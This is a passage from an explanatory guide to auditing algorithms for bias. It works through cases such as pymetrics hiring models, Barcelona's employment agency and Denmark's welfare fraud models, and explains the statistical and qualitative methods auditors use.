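The studies also used different cut-offs. In 2020 the models had to pass at the 50th and 70th percentiles of the scores, while the 2026 study counted every score above 0.5 as a recommendation. The 2020 verdict applied only to pymetrics' standard models, not those it customised for clients. The company could therefore have followed its testing procedure while some of its models disadvantaged Black applicants in practice.

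The later study is also limited because about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their counts too low, because they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. But if applicants who reported their race play differently from those who didn't, the ratios could be too high or too low. The researchers also had no independent measure of who would have done the job well. In US law, adverse impact can justify an investigation without proving that an employer acted illegally. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

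### People whom every employer rejects

Comparing groups can hide what happens to one person across many jobs. Of the pymetrics applicants who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If rejections had been independent, at the average rate of 42% per position, about 3% would have been rejected for all four. Of the 522 people who applied for ten positions, 4% (about 21 people) were rejected for all ten. Pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor session can hurt their chances with several employers. These people need not share any protected characteristic, so an audit that compared only racial groups and sexes could miss them.

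The cause is harder to establish, because weak candidates would fail repeatedly even if every employer used its own method. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used a correspondence study that had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies, and found that its rejections were close to independent. But that study used résumés designed to be equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that could cause repeated rejections among real applicants.

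A simulation provides better evidence. pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Each of the 939 people with usable results received recommendations from at least 52 models, so they all met the software's standards for some jobs.

### Parity at the end of a seven-stage process

An average over a whole process can hide as much as an average over jobs. *Applied and Filtered* examines Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, which matches registered jobseekers with vacancies. Its analysts search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue and send employers a shortlist. The auditing organisation Eticas analysed about 497,000 records, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022.

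Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists were less even. For jobs that paid €15,000 to €24,000 a year, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.786. The ratio was 0.829 for higher-paid jobs and 1.010 for lower-paid ones. It was 0.758 for full-time jobs, while women had a slight advantage for part-time jobs. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men. Some of the disadvantage arose before the shortlist, because the vacancies matched to women's profiles had minimum salaries €1,147 lower on average than those matched to men's. A gap remained within 15 of 20 sectors.

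*Applied and Filtered* presents the overall hiring figure as the result a test of the model alone would have given, but that figure also reflects choices made by analysts and employers, and the auditors had no access to TalentClue's matching method. Their comparison therefore shows what an average over the whole process hides, not what a test of the software would miss. The hiring figure is also among the least reliable in the study, because the agency did not systematically collect data on what happened after it sent a shortlist.

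The five-year average hides a fall in the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates, from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The rates themselves also fell, from about 18% to 9%, which alone would have cut the gap to about 3.3 points. Women's chances relative to men's seem to have improved too, though the reason is unclear from the data.

The most striking omission was of people aged 55 and over, who made up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force but did not appear in the records. No ratio could have revealed this, because there was no selection rate to calculate for them. The auditors noticed their absence by comparing the records with an official labour force survey. Older people may not have registered, searches and employers' requirements may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset.

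To look for causes, the auditors mapped the seven stages of the process and noted what the agency could not check at each one.

| Stage | What the agency could not check |
|---|---|
| 1. An employer submits a vacancy | Whether its requirements excluded people unfairly, as no review procedure existed |
| 2. The agency assigns an analyst | How one analyst's decisions compared with another's |
| 3. The analyst chooses search terms | Which terms the analyst used |
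| 4. TalentClue filters candidates | How the platform matched people, and which filters the analyst used |
| 5. TalentClue returns profiles | Whom the search had left out |
| 6. The analyst makes a shortlist | Why the analyst included or rejected someone |
| 7. The employer interviews and hires | What happened to most shortlisted candidates |

The map showed, as outcome data could not, that TalentClue let analysts filter candidates by sex and age and that nobody recorded when they did so. An analyst could therefore have excluded all women or everyone over 50 from a search undetected. The map also shows why the audit cannot assign blame for a gap, since the pool of candidates, the platform and the analysts could all have contributed to it.

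This is qualitative evidence about an organisation rather than about candidates' experience. The audit reports no interviews with candidates, and its funding conditions limited it to bias and fairness, so it does not show whether older people tried to register and gave up, or what harm repeated rejection caused.

### Small groups and many tests

Non-binary candidates had the lowest shortlisting ratio in Barcelona. Analysts shortlisted 3.51% of them and 11.89% of men, a ratio of 0.295. But the data contained only 285 records for non-binary candidates, so their rate is based on ten shortlistings, and a few more or fewer would have changed it considerably.

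Suppose a system selects 20% of a group of 50 people and 30% of a very large group. The ratio of these rates is 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule. An auditor can measure the uncertainty in this ratio with a 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples.

1. The standard error of the small group's rate is √(0.20 × 0.80 / 50), or about 0.057. The large group's rate is so precise that its own error hardly matters.
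2. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 0.11, or 11 percentage points.
3. The gap is 10 points, so the interval runs from about −1 to 21 points.

The true gap could be twice as large as the measured one, or there might be no gap. With 500 people in the small group, the margin would shrink to about 3.5 points and the interval would run from 6.5 to 13.5 points, which excludes zero.

A version of the calculation suited to low percentages puts the shortlisting rate for Barcelona's non-binary candidates between about 1.9% and 6.3%. Even the upper end is only about half the men's rate, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the calculation assumes independent records, and one person who matched several vacancies would appear several times. *Applied and Filtered* also reports that 24% of the records lack a gender, which is hard to reconcile with its counts of more than 240,000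 each for men and women.

Small groups can also make a system look fair. With 50 people in a group and a true comparison rate of 30%, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is at least about 17 percentage points. Statisticians call this threshold the *minimum detectable effect*. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN* that finding no disparity may mean that none exists, that the auditors looked in the wrong place, or that the group was too small. In their tests on synthetic medical data, the size of a gap relative to its minimum detectable effect predicted statistical significance better than the size of the gap alone. The problem is worse for error rates, because each one is calculated from only part of the group. Auditors who find no disparity should therefore report the smallest gap their test could reliably have detected.

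Dividing people into more groups also creates more chances for a false alarm. Auditors commonly call a difference significant if chance alone would produce a difference that large or larger less than 5% of the time. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests on a system with no disparities, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The *Bonferroni correction* deals with this by dividing the 5% limit by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result must have a *p-value* (the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large) below 0.25%. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but auditors can miss real disparities. The *Benjamini–Hochberg correction* is less strict and limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the disparities an auditor reports.

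Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.20. Using the Benjamini–Hochberg method, the auditor ranks them from smallest to largest and compares them, in order, with limits of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third is the last to fall below its limit, so the auditor reports the first three. Without a correction the auditor would report four, and with the Bonferroni correction only one.

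Bommasani and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction in their main results. Without it, 136 positions, or 17.6% of those tested, had adverse impact against Black applicants. The correction reduced this number to 82, and the number for Hispanic applicants from 46 to 6. The researchers add that the uncorrected results may matter just as much to a regulator, who might investigate one employer over one job.

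The Barcelona audit reports no correction for multiple comparisons, although it tested 20 sectors and many other subgroups. Its main findings on pay and full-time work had p-values below 0.001 and large samples, so they would probably remain significant after a correction. Its claim that women made up a smaller share of the shortlist than of the matched pool in four of the 20 sectors deserves more caution.

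### Who chooses the categories

Researchers have to define a group before they can count its members. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) criticise researchers for treating race as a fixed attribute of a person. They regard race as a product of institutions and social relations, with several dimensions that may not match. For example, the race someone selects on a form may differ from the race an interviewer perceives.

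The best way to group people depends on how discrimination might occur. If a recruiter guesses race from a name or photograph, perceived race matters most. If a model uses game results, the important difference might be in schooling or familiarity with such games, which could vary widely within one racial category.

The pymetrics studies used official US categories, which Wilson and colleagues had agreed not to question. But many applicants lived outside the US, and London was the most common city in the later dataset. A software developer in Mumbai and a Chinese American graduate in California could both count as "Asian". If a model favoured one of these groups over the other, the category would hide the difference, just as pooling jobs does. The Barcelona data recorded country of origin instead, so a candidate born in Spain to Moroccan parents would count as Spanish even if employers treated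 them as foreign.

Finer categories would help, but they produce smaller groups with wider uncertainty intervals, and they require more tests. Auditors cannot resolve this trade-off with statistics. Hanna and colleagues urge researchers to consider the perspectives of the people a system affects most, who may know of distinctions missing from official forms. An auditor can then choose a few important comparisons in advance, which also limits the number of tests.

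### Searching for groups without demographic data

Sometimes the necessary category is missing from the data. European data protection law restricts the collection of information on ethnicity, religion and health, so an agency may be unable to compare ethnic groups. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution, a tool that sorts people by the information an agency does hold and looks for a set of similar people whom the system treats differently from everyone else.

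The method, *hierarchical bias-aware clustering*, groups records with similar characteristics into *clusters*. For an algorithm that flags students for a fraud check, it works as follows.

1. The auditor chooses a measure of treatment, such as 1 for each flagged student and 0 for each of the others. The average in any cluster is then its selection rate.
2. The auditor sets aside some of the records for a later test.
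3. The program starts with the remaining records in one cluster and splits it in two, putting similar students together. For numbers such as age, each cluster has a centre made of its average values, and each student joins the nearest one. For categories such as type of education, the centre consists of the most common values.
4. The program finds the cluster in which the measure varies most and splits it. With yes-or-no flags, this is the cluster with a selection rate closest to 50%. It repeats this step a set number of times.
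5. The program assigns each of the records set aside in step 2 to the cluster with the nearest centre.
6. Using only those records, the auditor compares the cluster that deviates most with all other students. Repeated random resampling, known as *bootstrapping*, shows how large a gap chance could produce if there were no real difference.
7. The auditor applies the Bonferroni correction.

Suppose the search covers 1,000 students. The first split produces a cluster of 600, 10% of whom are flagged, and a cluster of 400, 45% of whom are flagged. The second cluster varies more, so the program splits it into two clusters of 200, with 70% flagged in one and 20% in the other. The cluster with 70% flagged stands out, since only 12.5% of the other 800 students are flagged. The auditor then checks whether the gap also appears in the records set aside.

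This last check, known as *sample splitting*, is necessary because the search looks for unusual groups. Even if every cluster had the same true selection rate, one would have the highest measured rate by luck. Testing it on the same records would mean counting that luck as evidence of a real difference. The original 2021 version of the method, by Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya, did not specify such a test. Holstege and colleagues added one and found that sample splitting and the Bonferroni correction together prevented false findings in their trials.

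The tool cannot detect a disadvantage in a group if no recorded variable helps distinguish that group. It also cannot show whether a cluster corresponds to a protected group. If an algorithm gives higher scores to young people in vocational education, the tool may simply return them as a cluster. When Holstege and colleagues tried the tool on Dutch student grant checks, they needed official statistics on migration background to confirm that the cluster it found matched a group already known to be at a disadvantage.

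## What can interviews and case studies establish?

The clustering tool can search only what an agency has recorded. To learn how Maria coped without her benefit, or what her caseworker thought a high score meant, an auditor has to ask people, watch them work, or read what they wrote at the time.

### Asking, watching and reading

Interviews can show how someone experienced and understood a process. Most auditors use *semi-structured* interviews, in which they prepare a list of topics but also follow up on what the person says. An interviewer might ask Maria to go through the four months in order before asking her opinion of the agency, so that her opinion doesn't influence her account. Interviews with people who build or run a system can show what they were trying to do and what got in their way. Malone-Gawu (2025), in *Beyond the Algorithm*, interviewed nine AI practitioners, many of whom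 described weak enforcement of ethical standards.

A focus group brings together several people with something in common, and is useful for finding out which experiences they share. One person's story often reminds another of something similar. But a confident speaker can steer the group, and few people will describe a humiliating experience in front of strangers.

In a diary study, participants record events soon after they happen, usually for days or weeks. Diaries show when a problem comes up in someone's daily life and how the person reacts. They suit small, repeated problems that people would forget before an interview, although keeping a diary may make people notice more problems than they otherwise would.

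Observation shows what staff actually do, which may differ from what they or their managers say. The sociologist Angèle Christin observed American criminal courts for *Algorithms in Practice* (2017) and found that legal professionals often didn't use risk scores the way managers said they did.

Case files establish what happened to a particular person, in what order, and what reasons staff gave at the time. They record dates that people misremember, and a collection of them can suggest a pattern, as lawyers' files did in the Netherlands. But officials write most of the file, so it may record that someone missed a deadline but not why. Internal documents, such as design papers, manuals and contracts, can show what the designers knew and chose. But they describe how the system was meant to work, and staff may have stopped following that design years ago.

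### What the numbers leave out

Calculating an error rate requires first deciding what counts as an error. In *Qualitative Analysis for Human Centered AI*, Papakyriakopoulos, Watkins and colleagues describe how the face recognition software Uber used to verify drivers' identities wrongly locked transgender drivers out of their accounts, which kept them from working. Academic researchers discovered this through qualitative work after the launch, and by 2021 Uber let transgender drivers update their photographs before a check.

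The same kind of research found that drivers were pulling over in dangerous traffic or stopping in dark car parks at night to comply with the checks. In a test of the software's accuracy, those checks would have counted as successes whenever the face matched.

Case studies can also trace how a harm came about. An auditor lists the possible explanations and works out what evidence each would have left, a method social scientists call *process tracing*. For example, Maria's score might have prompted the investigation, or a neighbour might have reported her. If the caseworker opened the investigation before the software produced a score, the score can't have been the cause. Checking the order of events is a *hoop test*, which rules out an explanation that fails but doesn't prove one that passes. A note in the file that says "opened because of high score" would be strong evidence that the score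 was the cause, and looking for such a note is a *smoking-gun test*. Not finding one would prove little, because caseworkers don't write everything down.

Interviews and case studies help an auditor judge how serious an error was, which a confusion matrix does not record. An interviewer can ask how much money someone lost, how long they went without it, and whether any later repayment undid the damage.

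Finally, researchers can look for people who gave up or never applied, and who are therefore missing from selection rates. They usually find these people through organisations that already know them. In Denmark, for example, people generally have to apply for benefits online with a digital identity. For Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024), an investigation of the country's welfare system, the national organisation of women's shelters surveyed its caseworkers in October 2023. Caseworkers from 25 of the 45 shelters approached replied, and seven of them (28%) said that women in the shelters lacked the technology to apply. This is good evidence that the barrier exists, but it doesn't show how many women lost benefits, because the survey asked caseworkers rather than the women and 20 shelters did not answer.

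### Choosing whom to study

Statisticians prefer random samples because these let them estimate how common something is. Qualitative researchers usually choose people or cases for what they can reveal, a practice called *purposive sampling*. If researchers have time for only 20 interviews, a random draw from 10,000 claimants might include nobody who had lost a benefit after a false alarm.

Suppose an agency suspended 1,000 people's benefits last year, usually for about three weeks. A *typical case*, someone who lost three weeks' money, shows how the process normally works. An *extreme case*, such as someone who waited 14 months, can show which safeguards failed, since several probably had to fail for the delay to last that long.

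A *deviant case* is one that breaks the pattern. If most offices suspend anyone with a high score, but one office with similar claimants suspends almost nobody, the auditor should find out why. If its caseworkers telephone people before stopping their payments, for example, that would be evidence that the score alone doesn't cause the suspensions, and would suggest a cheap remedy.

Researchers often keep interviewing until no new themes come up, a point they call *saturation*. Saturation depends on who is in the sample. Twenty interviews with Danish-speaking homeowners could reach it without anyone mentioning translation or eviction.

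Whichever cases auditors choose, they should state the rule they used to choose them. Readers can learn a great deal from an extreme case if they know it is extreme, but they will overestimate the harm if they think it is typical. The contrasting pairs of defendants in *Machine Bias* carry this risk.

### What one case can prove

A single well-documented case proves that something can happen, which is enough to refute a universal claim. If an agency says that a caseworker always checks the papers before stopping a payment, one file showing a payment stopped without that check proves the agency wrong. A case can also show how the harm happened in that instance, if the evidence rules out the other explanations.

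A case study cannot show how often a harm happens, and a handful of interviews cannot show that a problem is rare. Suppose a problem affects 5% of claimants, and an auditor picks 12 claimants at random. The chance that none of the 12 has experienced it is 0.95¹², or about 54%. The auditor would need to pick 59 claimants to have a 95% chance of finding at least one who has. This calculation doesn't apply to a purposive sample, because not every claimant had a known chance of being selected.

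Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues warn against using qualitative findings in policy debates to generalise beyond the people studied. The warning applies mainly to claims about how common a problem is, since a mechanism found in one case may well operate in others. For example, if Maria missed a ten-day deadline because her bank takes two weeks to post statements, other customers of the same bank will miss it too, but the auditor still has to count them.

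### Amnesty's investigation in Denmark

*Coded Injustice* is a useful test of these methods because its researchers had almost no statistics. They examined Udbetaling Danmark, the agency that pays Denmark's pensions, child benefits, parental leave benefits and some other benefits. ATP, a pension company accountable to the state, supplies the agency's staff and builds its fraud models with outside contractors. The models flag current recipients, and caseworkers decide whether to investigate them. The agency's control team said it handled 5,000 to 6,000 cases a year, of which about 1,800 came from the models. Many of the others began with reports from neighbours or public authorities.

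The researchers worked in three stages between May 2022 and April 2024. In the first, which lasted until April 2023, they studied Danish law and earlier investigations, read model documents that Lighthouse Reports had obtained, and consulted academics, journalists and civil society groups.

The second stage ran from September 2023 to January 2024 and consisted of 34 interviews and two focus groups. Nine interviews were with officials, including the agency's data scientists and fraud controllers in two cities. The researchers also spoke to academics, community leaders and six women on benefits who had come to Denmark as refugees, three from Iraq, two from Syria and one from Lebanon. The focus groups had three and nine participants, all of whom had disabilities and all but one of whom were over 50.

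The researchers describe their methods in *How We Did It*, written for GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. In the third stage, they tried to find out how the system worked internally. They sent formal information requests to the agency, the employment ministry, the data protection authority and four municipalities.

Udbetaling Danmark released redacted documents on four models, although it reportedly used up to 60 in 2019. It refused a joint audit and withheld the code and data, arguing that the data was sensitive and that details of the models would help fraudsters. Amnesty International then asked for the models' outcomes by demographic group. The agency replied that it did not hold the demographic data and that it constantly overwrote its information on high-risk cases.

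Agency officials also said in an interview that they tried to keep the models' true positive rate, the share of real cases that a model catches, roughly equal across groups. It is hard to see how they could check this without demographic data, and they said they had kept no record of such tests. Even if the rates were equal, innocent people in one group could still be more likely to be flagged.

Shortly before publication, the agency did provide some figures for 2023.

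| Check | Cases taken from the model | Investigations opened | Benefit stopped or reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a claimant is really single | 412 | 292 | 135 |
| Whether a pensioner has moved abroad | 511 | 351 | 36 |
| Parental leave claims | 491 | 207 | 72 |

Amnesty International calculated that 54% of investigations into single status, 65% of those into parental leave and almost 90% of those into moves abroad led to no action. The agency had warned against this calculation, because some investigations opened in 2023 would finish later and some that finished in 2023 had opened earlier. The percentages are therefore rough, but only about 10% of investigations into moves abroad led to action, which would be low even after a sizeable correction. The figures can't show disparities between groups, because the agency did not break them down by group.

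### What the Danish evidence showed

The documents are the strongest part of the investigation. The "Really Single" model is used to find people who claim a single person's supplement but may be living with a partner. It repeatedly splits the claimants by characteristics such as income, length of residence and the size of their home. If a few splits are enough to separate someone from everyone else, that person counts as unusual and gets a higher risk score. A chart in the documents shows that two housing measures, one of them for "atypical" residents, strongly influenced the score.

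"Model Abroad" estimates how strongly a person is tied to other countries, using citizenship and other information. The agency's papers record an agreement to focus the search on people with medium or strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. So the documents establish that foreign ties helped determine whom the agency investigated. They do not show how many more foreign citizens the agency investigated as a result, or how many of them had done nothing wrong.

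In interviews, officials confirmed that investigators looked at public social media profiles. They disagreed about whether the models worked. The agency's control team wanted more cases from the models, while an official in Copenhagen's fraud unit doubted that the models were useful and said that most of the cases the agency sent involved no fraud.

Benefit recipients described serious harm, but much of it had no clear connection to an algorithm. One man's municipality sent him a letter suggesting that he register as separated because his wife of 46 years had moved into a nursing home. Although her medical records listed 13 operations, a woman injured by an explosion in Iraq spent four years in work trials run by municipal staff before she was granted early retirement.

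Danish law doesn't require authorities to tell people that an algorithm flagged them, so most claimants could not have connected their experience to an algorithm even if one had flagged them. *How We Did It* blurs the distinction between fraud investigations and municipal reassessments. It presents one participant's comparison to having a gun pointed at you as a description of being investigated for fraud, but in *Coded Injustice* the same remark comes from a discussion of how municipalities repeatedly reassess disabled people.

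The investigation also reasonably infers that the models could single out migrants, disabled people and people on low incomes. *Coded Injustice* cites a 2022 study in which 3% of older people in the Danish majority lived in extended families, compared with 22% of those from Turkey and 41% of those from Pakistan. If a model treats crowded homes as suspicious, it may flag these minorities more often. But the percentages describe older people in general, while the model screens only people who claim to be single. Without selection rates for that population, the disparity remains a risk inferred from the design. *Coded Injustice* usually calls it a "risk", but also states that Model Abroad directly discriminates by nationality, which is a legal conclusion about the inputs, not a measurement of outcomes.

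Udbetaling Danmark rejected the finding that discriminatory structures were built into its models. It said that a caseworker reviews every case before any action and that its checks are lawful and proportionate. It also said that citizenship carries little weight in Model Abroad, which flags people only if they have weak ties to Denmark and medium or strong ties elsewhere. That would reduce the effect of citizenship, but Udbetaling Danmark still confirmed that the model uses it. The government's labour market agency said that supervision was adequate and that people who could not use digital services could get help or an exemption. Disabled participants had described difficulty getting access, so the legal exemption may not reach everyone who needs it.

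The dispute continued after publication. The newspaper Politiken had reported that Udbetaling Danmark used data on people's precise location. Beskæftigelsesministeriet's *Orientering om redegørelse fra Udbetaling Danmarks bestyrelse om de faktuelle forhold* (2024), a letter from the employment minister to a parliamentary committee, passed on the agency's account of the facts, including its statement that it does not use such data.

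### Speech recognition, measured and lived with

Unlike the Danish investigation, research on speech recognition had a measured disparity to set beside people's accounts. In *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested transcription software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They calculated the *word error rate*, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. It averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

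The gap was just as large when the researchers compared identical phrases spoken by both groups, which suggested that the software had trouble with pronunciation rather than vocabulary or grammar. However, all the white speakers came from California and the Black speakers came from the eastern United States, so region may account for part of the gap.

The word error rate doesn't show how speakers experienced the errors. Zion Mengesha, one of Koenecke's co-authors, led a diary study of African American users, published in 2021 as *"I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive."* Errors made participants think about their race and where they came from, and left them feeling that the technology had not been made for people like them. Participants also changed how they spoke to be understood.

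If people have learned to alter their speech for a device, the error rate in the device's logs will understate the problem, because the logs contain only the altered speech. The 2020 study avoided this by using ordinary interviews between people.

Those results are for software from 2020. Newer audio models answer speech directly, so an accent can affect the quality of the answer as well as the accuracy of a transcript. *VIBE* (2026) tested whether such models respond differently to different accents, then repeated the test on a second set of recordings, from 24 speakers. In both sets, the differences were largest when the models gave advice (an average bias score of 8.25 on the second set) and smallest when they reviewed candidates (1.97). The models also ranked similarly from most to least biased on both sets, with a correlation of 0.76, so the result probably doesn't depend on one collection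 of voices.

Other tests gave less clear results. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), an AI judge rated the helpfulness of answers to speakers with six accents. The average ratings for Southern British and Eastern European accents differed by 0.59 points for the model LFM2-Audio, while the largest gap for Qwen3-Omni was 0.14. In 88% of comparisons, the answers were equally respectful. But when the judge instead picked the best and worst answers from a group, no accent differed significantly from mainstream US English. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) found nine models relatively robust to the speaker's gender but highly sensitive to the language spoken and the order of the answer options.

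Diaries would be less useful for finding this newer kind of bias. A speaker can see a garbled transcript, but someone who gets polite and slightly worse advice can't tell that a person with another accent got better advice. Only a comparison across many speakers can reveal the difference. Diaries and interviews could still show what people did with the advice and what harm resulted.

### Objections and safeguards

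Critics most often object that qualitative evidence is anecdotal, because a vivid story can persuade people even if it is exceptional. Researchers respond by checking each account against independent evidence, which they call *triangulation*. For Maria, that would mean comparing her account with her bank statements and the agency's file. Researchers also search for cases that contradict their explanation, and report how many interviewees raised a point and how many did not. Amnesty International pieced together its description of the Danish models from redacted documents, interviews with the agency's staff and meetings with journalists, but it could not check every personal story against several sources in this way. Even with good checks, researchers choose which quotations to print, and confidentiality usually prevents readers from seeing the rest.

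People who volunteer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 200 of 10,000 investigated claimants suffered serious harm. If an auditor invites all of them and 30% of the harmed people but only 3% of the others agree to take part, the volunteers will be 60 harmed people and 294 others. About 17% of the volunteers will have suffered serious harm, compared with 2% of all the investigated claimants. Auditors can reduce this distortion by drawing names from case files and recruiting through several routes.

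In Denmark the researchers had to rely on partner organisations to find participants. These organisations know people whom officials cannot easily reach, but those people tend to be ones with problems. Several of the most quoted focus group participants held senior posts in the disability organisation that hosted the discussions, and some described members' experiences as well as their own. Senior staff know about many cases, but their accounts of members' experiences are second-hand, and they have an interest in defending the organisation's position.

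Interviewers can influence the answers. Asking "How did the algorithm harm you?" presumes that an algorithm was involved and that it caused harm, which "What happened after the letter came?" avoids. Researchers therefore test their questions in advance and keep recordings where participants consent. Two people may then independently label the same passages by theme, which is called *coding*, and calculate how far they agree beyond chance. Suppose each person applies a label to half of 100 passages, and their decisions match on 80. Chance alone would produce about 50 matches. *Cohen's kappa*, a standard measure of agreement, is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement.

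A high kappa shows that two people read the passages the same way, but they may share assumptions. This matters when the researchers work for a campaigning organisation. Researchers can partly guard against it by sending the findings to the authorities before publication and printing their replies, as Amnesty International did. They can also show interviewees a draft to correct, although interviewees may use the chance to withdraw something true that they regret saying.

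Fear of reprisal is harder to deal with. Someone who depends on an agency for rent has good reason not to criticise it, and GIJN reports that the Danish researchers struggled to find people willing to talk about fraud investigations. Changing names, meeting on neutral ground and recruiting through trusted groups all help. But a changed name offers little protection to someone with a rare disability in a small town, and removing more details makes the story harder for others to check. The people with the most to lose are also the most likely to stay away, so fear keeps the worst examples out of the study. Self-selection can also exaggerate how common a harm is, and an auditor has no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

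## How are the two kinds of evidence joined?

Some people may be too afraid to be interviewed, and others may be missing from the statistics because the agency never recorded them. An auditor who uses both interviews and statistics has to decide which to collect first, because early findings can change what the auditor looks for next.

### Three designs

Social scientists call research that combines statistics with case studies "mixed methods". *A Concise Introduction to Mixed Methods Research* describes three core designs, which differ mainly in the order of the work.

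In an *exploratory sequential* design, researchers start with interviews or case files and use what they learn to decide what to measure. This suits an unfamiliar system, where the auditor doesn't yet know which groups or harms matter. If several claimants mention that caseworkers reject statements from online banks, the auditor can count how often that happens. But the auditor may never count a problem that nobody mentioned in the early interviews.

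An *explanatory sequential* design starts with the statistics. Researchers then follow up with qualitative work before interpreting the results, according to Harvard Catalyst, Harvard University's clinical research centre. Auditors can use this design when they have good records and can trace a row of data back to a person. In Amsterdam the reporters received only totals, so they could not have picked individual cases from their results.

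In a *convergent* design, researchers collect both kinds of evidence over the same period, analyse them separately and compare the findings. Creswell (2006) calls this the triangulation design and describes it as the most common way of mixing methods. It suits audits that have a short deadline or where the agency refuses access and the auditor must use whatever evidence is available. The drawback is that the statistics and the case studies can describe different people.

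Auditors can also go back and forth. Creswell's list of older designs includes one called "iterative" and another called "sandwich".

### A protocol in six steps

*Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, describes how Eticas, which also audited Barcelona's employment agency, works with affected communities, from choosing a system to recommending remedies. It advises auditors to plan around how the community intends to use the results, for example to bring a lawsuit. Adding case selection from the explanatory design to this approach gives six steps.

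1. Map the decision chain. For each step, the auditor notes who acts, who has power over them and what record they leave.
2. Agree with affected people on which groups to compare and which harms to count, before anyone has seen results.
3. Measure at each stage, comparing only the people who reached it.
4. Select cases from the statistical results, including some people who came through the same stage unharmed.
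5. Test rival explanations through process tracing.
6. Set the statistics and the cases side by side for each stage, including any disagreements.

Community organisations can contribute data as well as opinions. For a study of ride-hailing prices, a Roma organisation gave Eticas settlement locations that were missing from official records.

### The protocol applied to a benefits check

Suppose Maria's agency pays housing benefit to 10,000 people, of whom 2,000 are immigrants. The auditor maps the chain of decisions. Software flags a claim, and a caseworker decides whether to investigate it and may suspend payment until an investigator reaches a decision. The ten-day deadline for sending papers appears only in the office manual, so an auditor who read just the software's documentation would miss it.

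The auditor then meets 15 claimants and the staff of a tenants' advice centre. Several immigrants describe trouble getting documents from abroad, so the group asks to compare immigrants with everyone else. The agency had proposed counting wrong final decisions as the harm. The claimants object that the agency usually corrects its mistakes, but only after they have missed the rent. The group chooses to count every suspension of someone whom the investigator later clears.

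| Stage | Immigrants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| All claimants | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Software flags the claim | 200 (10% of claimants) | 800 (10%) |
| Caseworker investigates | 160 (80% of those flagged) | 640 (80%) |
| Caseworker suspends payment | 96 (60% of those investigated) | 192 (30%) |
| Investigator later clears the claimant | 72 (75% of those suspended) | 144 (75%) |

The software flags the same share of immigrants as of other claimants, so comparing its selection rates would show no disparity. A gap of 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 22 to 38) appears when caseworkers suspend payments. Wrongful suspensions affect 36 of every 1,000 immigrants and 18 of every 1,000 other claimants.

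For case studies, the auditor randomly selects eight people from each of three groups: immigrants whose payments stopped and whom the investigator later cleared, immigrants who kept their payments during an investigation, and non-immigrants who lost their payments but were innocent. Random selection keeps the auditor from choosing the most dramatic stories. The auditor includes immigrants who kept their payments because something must have gone differently in their cases.

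The gap has at least three possible explanations. Caseworkers may distrust immigrants, in which case we would expect them to suspend immigrants more often than other people who sent the same papers. Immigrants' files may contain stronger signs of fraud, which the caseworkers' notes should record. Or immigrants may miss the deadline more often, in which case the suspensions should come on day 11.

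The case files suggest that the deadline is the more likely explanation. In seven of the eight cases where an immigrant lost payments, the caseworker had asked for statements from a foreign bank and stopped the money on day 11. The claimants say their banks took about three weeks to provide them. Caseworkers had asked only two of the eight immigrants who kept their payments for foreign bank statements, and both could download them.

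To find out how common the problem is, the auditor returns to the records and counts all 800 investigations.

| Caseworker's request | Immigrants suspended | Other claimants suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for foreign bank statements | 80 of 100 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Did not ask for them | 16 of 60 (27%) | 160 of 600 (27%) |

Among people who received the same request, caseworkers suspended both groups at the same rate, which counts against distrust as the explanation at this stage. The overall gap in suspensions arises because caseworkers asked 63% of the immigrants they investigated for foreign statements, but only 6% of the others.

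This explains the disparity but doesn't justify it. Immigrants still lose their payments twice as often, and the auditor still has to check whether caseworkers ask everyone with a foreign account or mainly immigrants. A longer deadline would be a cheap remedy and would also test this explanation. If the deadline is the cause, the suspension rate among people with foreign accounts should fall towards 27%. If it reached 27%, the number of immigrants suspended would fall from 96 to about 43.

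Finally, the auditor puts the findings into one table, which mixed-methods researchers call a *joint display*.

| Stage | Statistics | Cases | What the auditor may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 10% of each group | Three immigrants blame their surnames | Selection rates are equal, but error rates remain unknown |
| Suspension | 60% of immigrants, 30% of others | Foreign banks cannot meet the deadline | The deadline puts immigrants at a disadvantage |
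| Final decision | Investigators clear 75% of each group | Rent debts outlast the suspension | Repaying the benefit does not undo the harm |

The auditor should leave the disagreement in the first row visible. Equal selection rates don't prove the three immigrants wrong, because innocent immigrants could still be flagged more often than other innocent claimants.

### Four possible results

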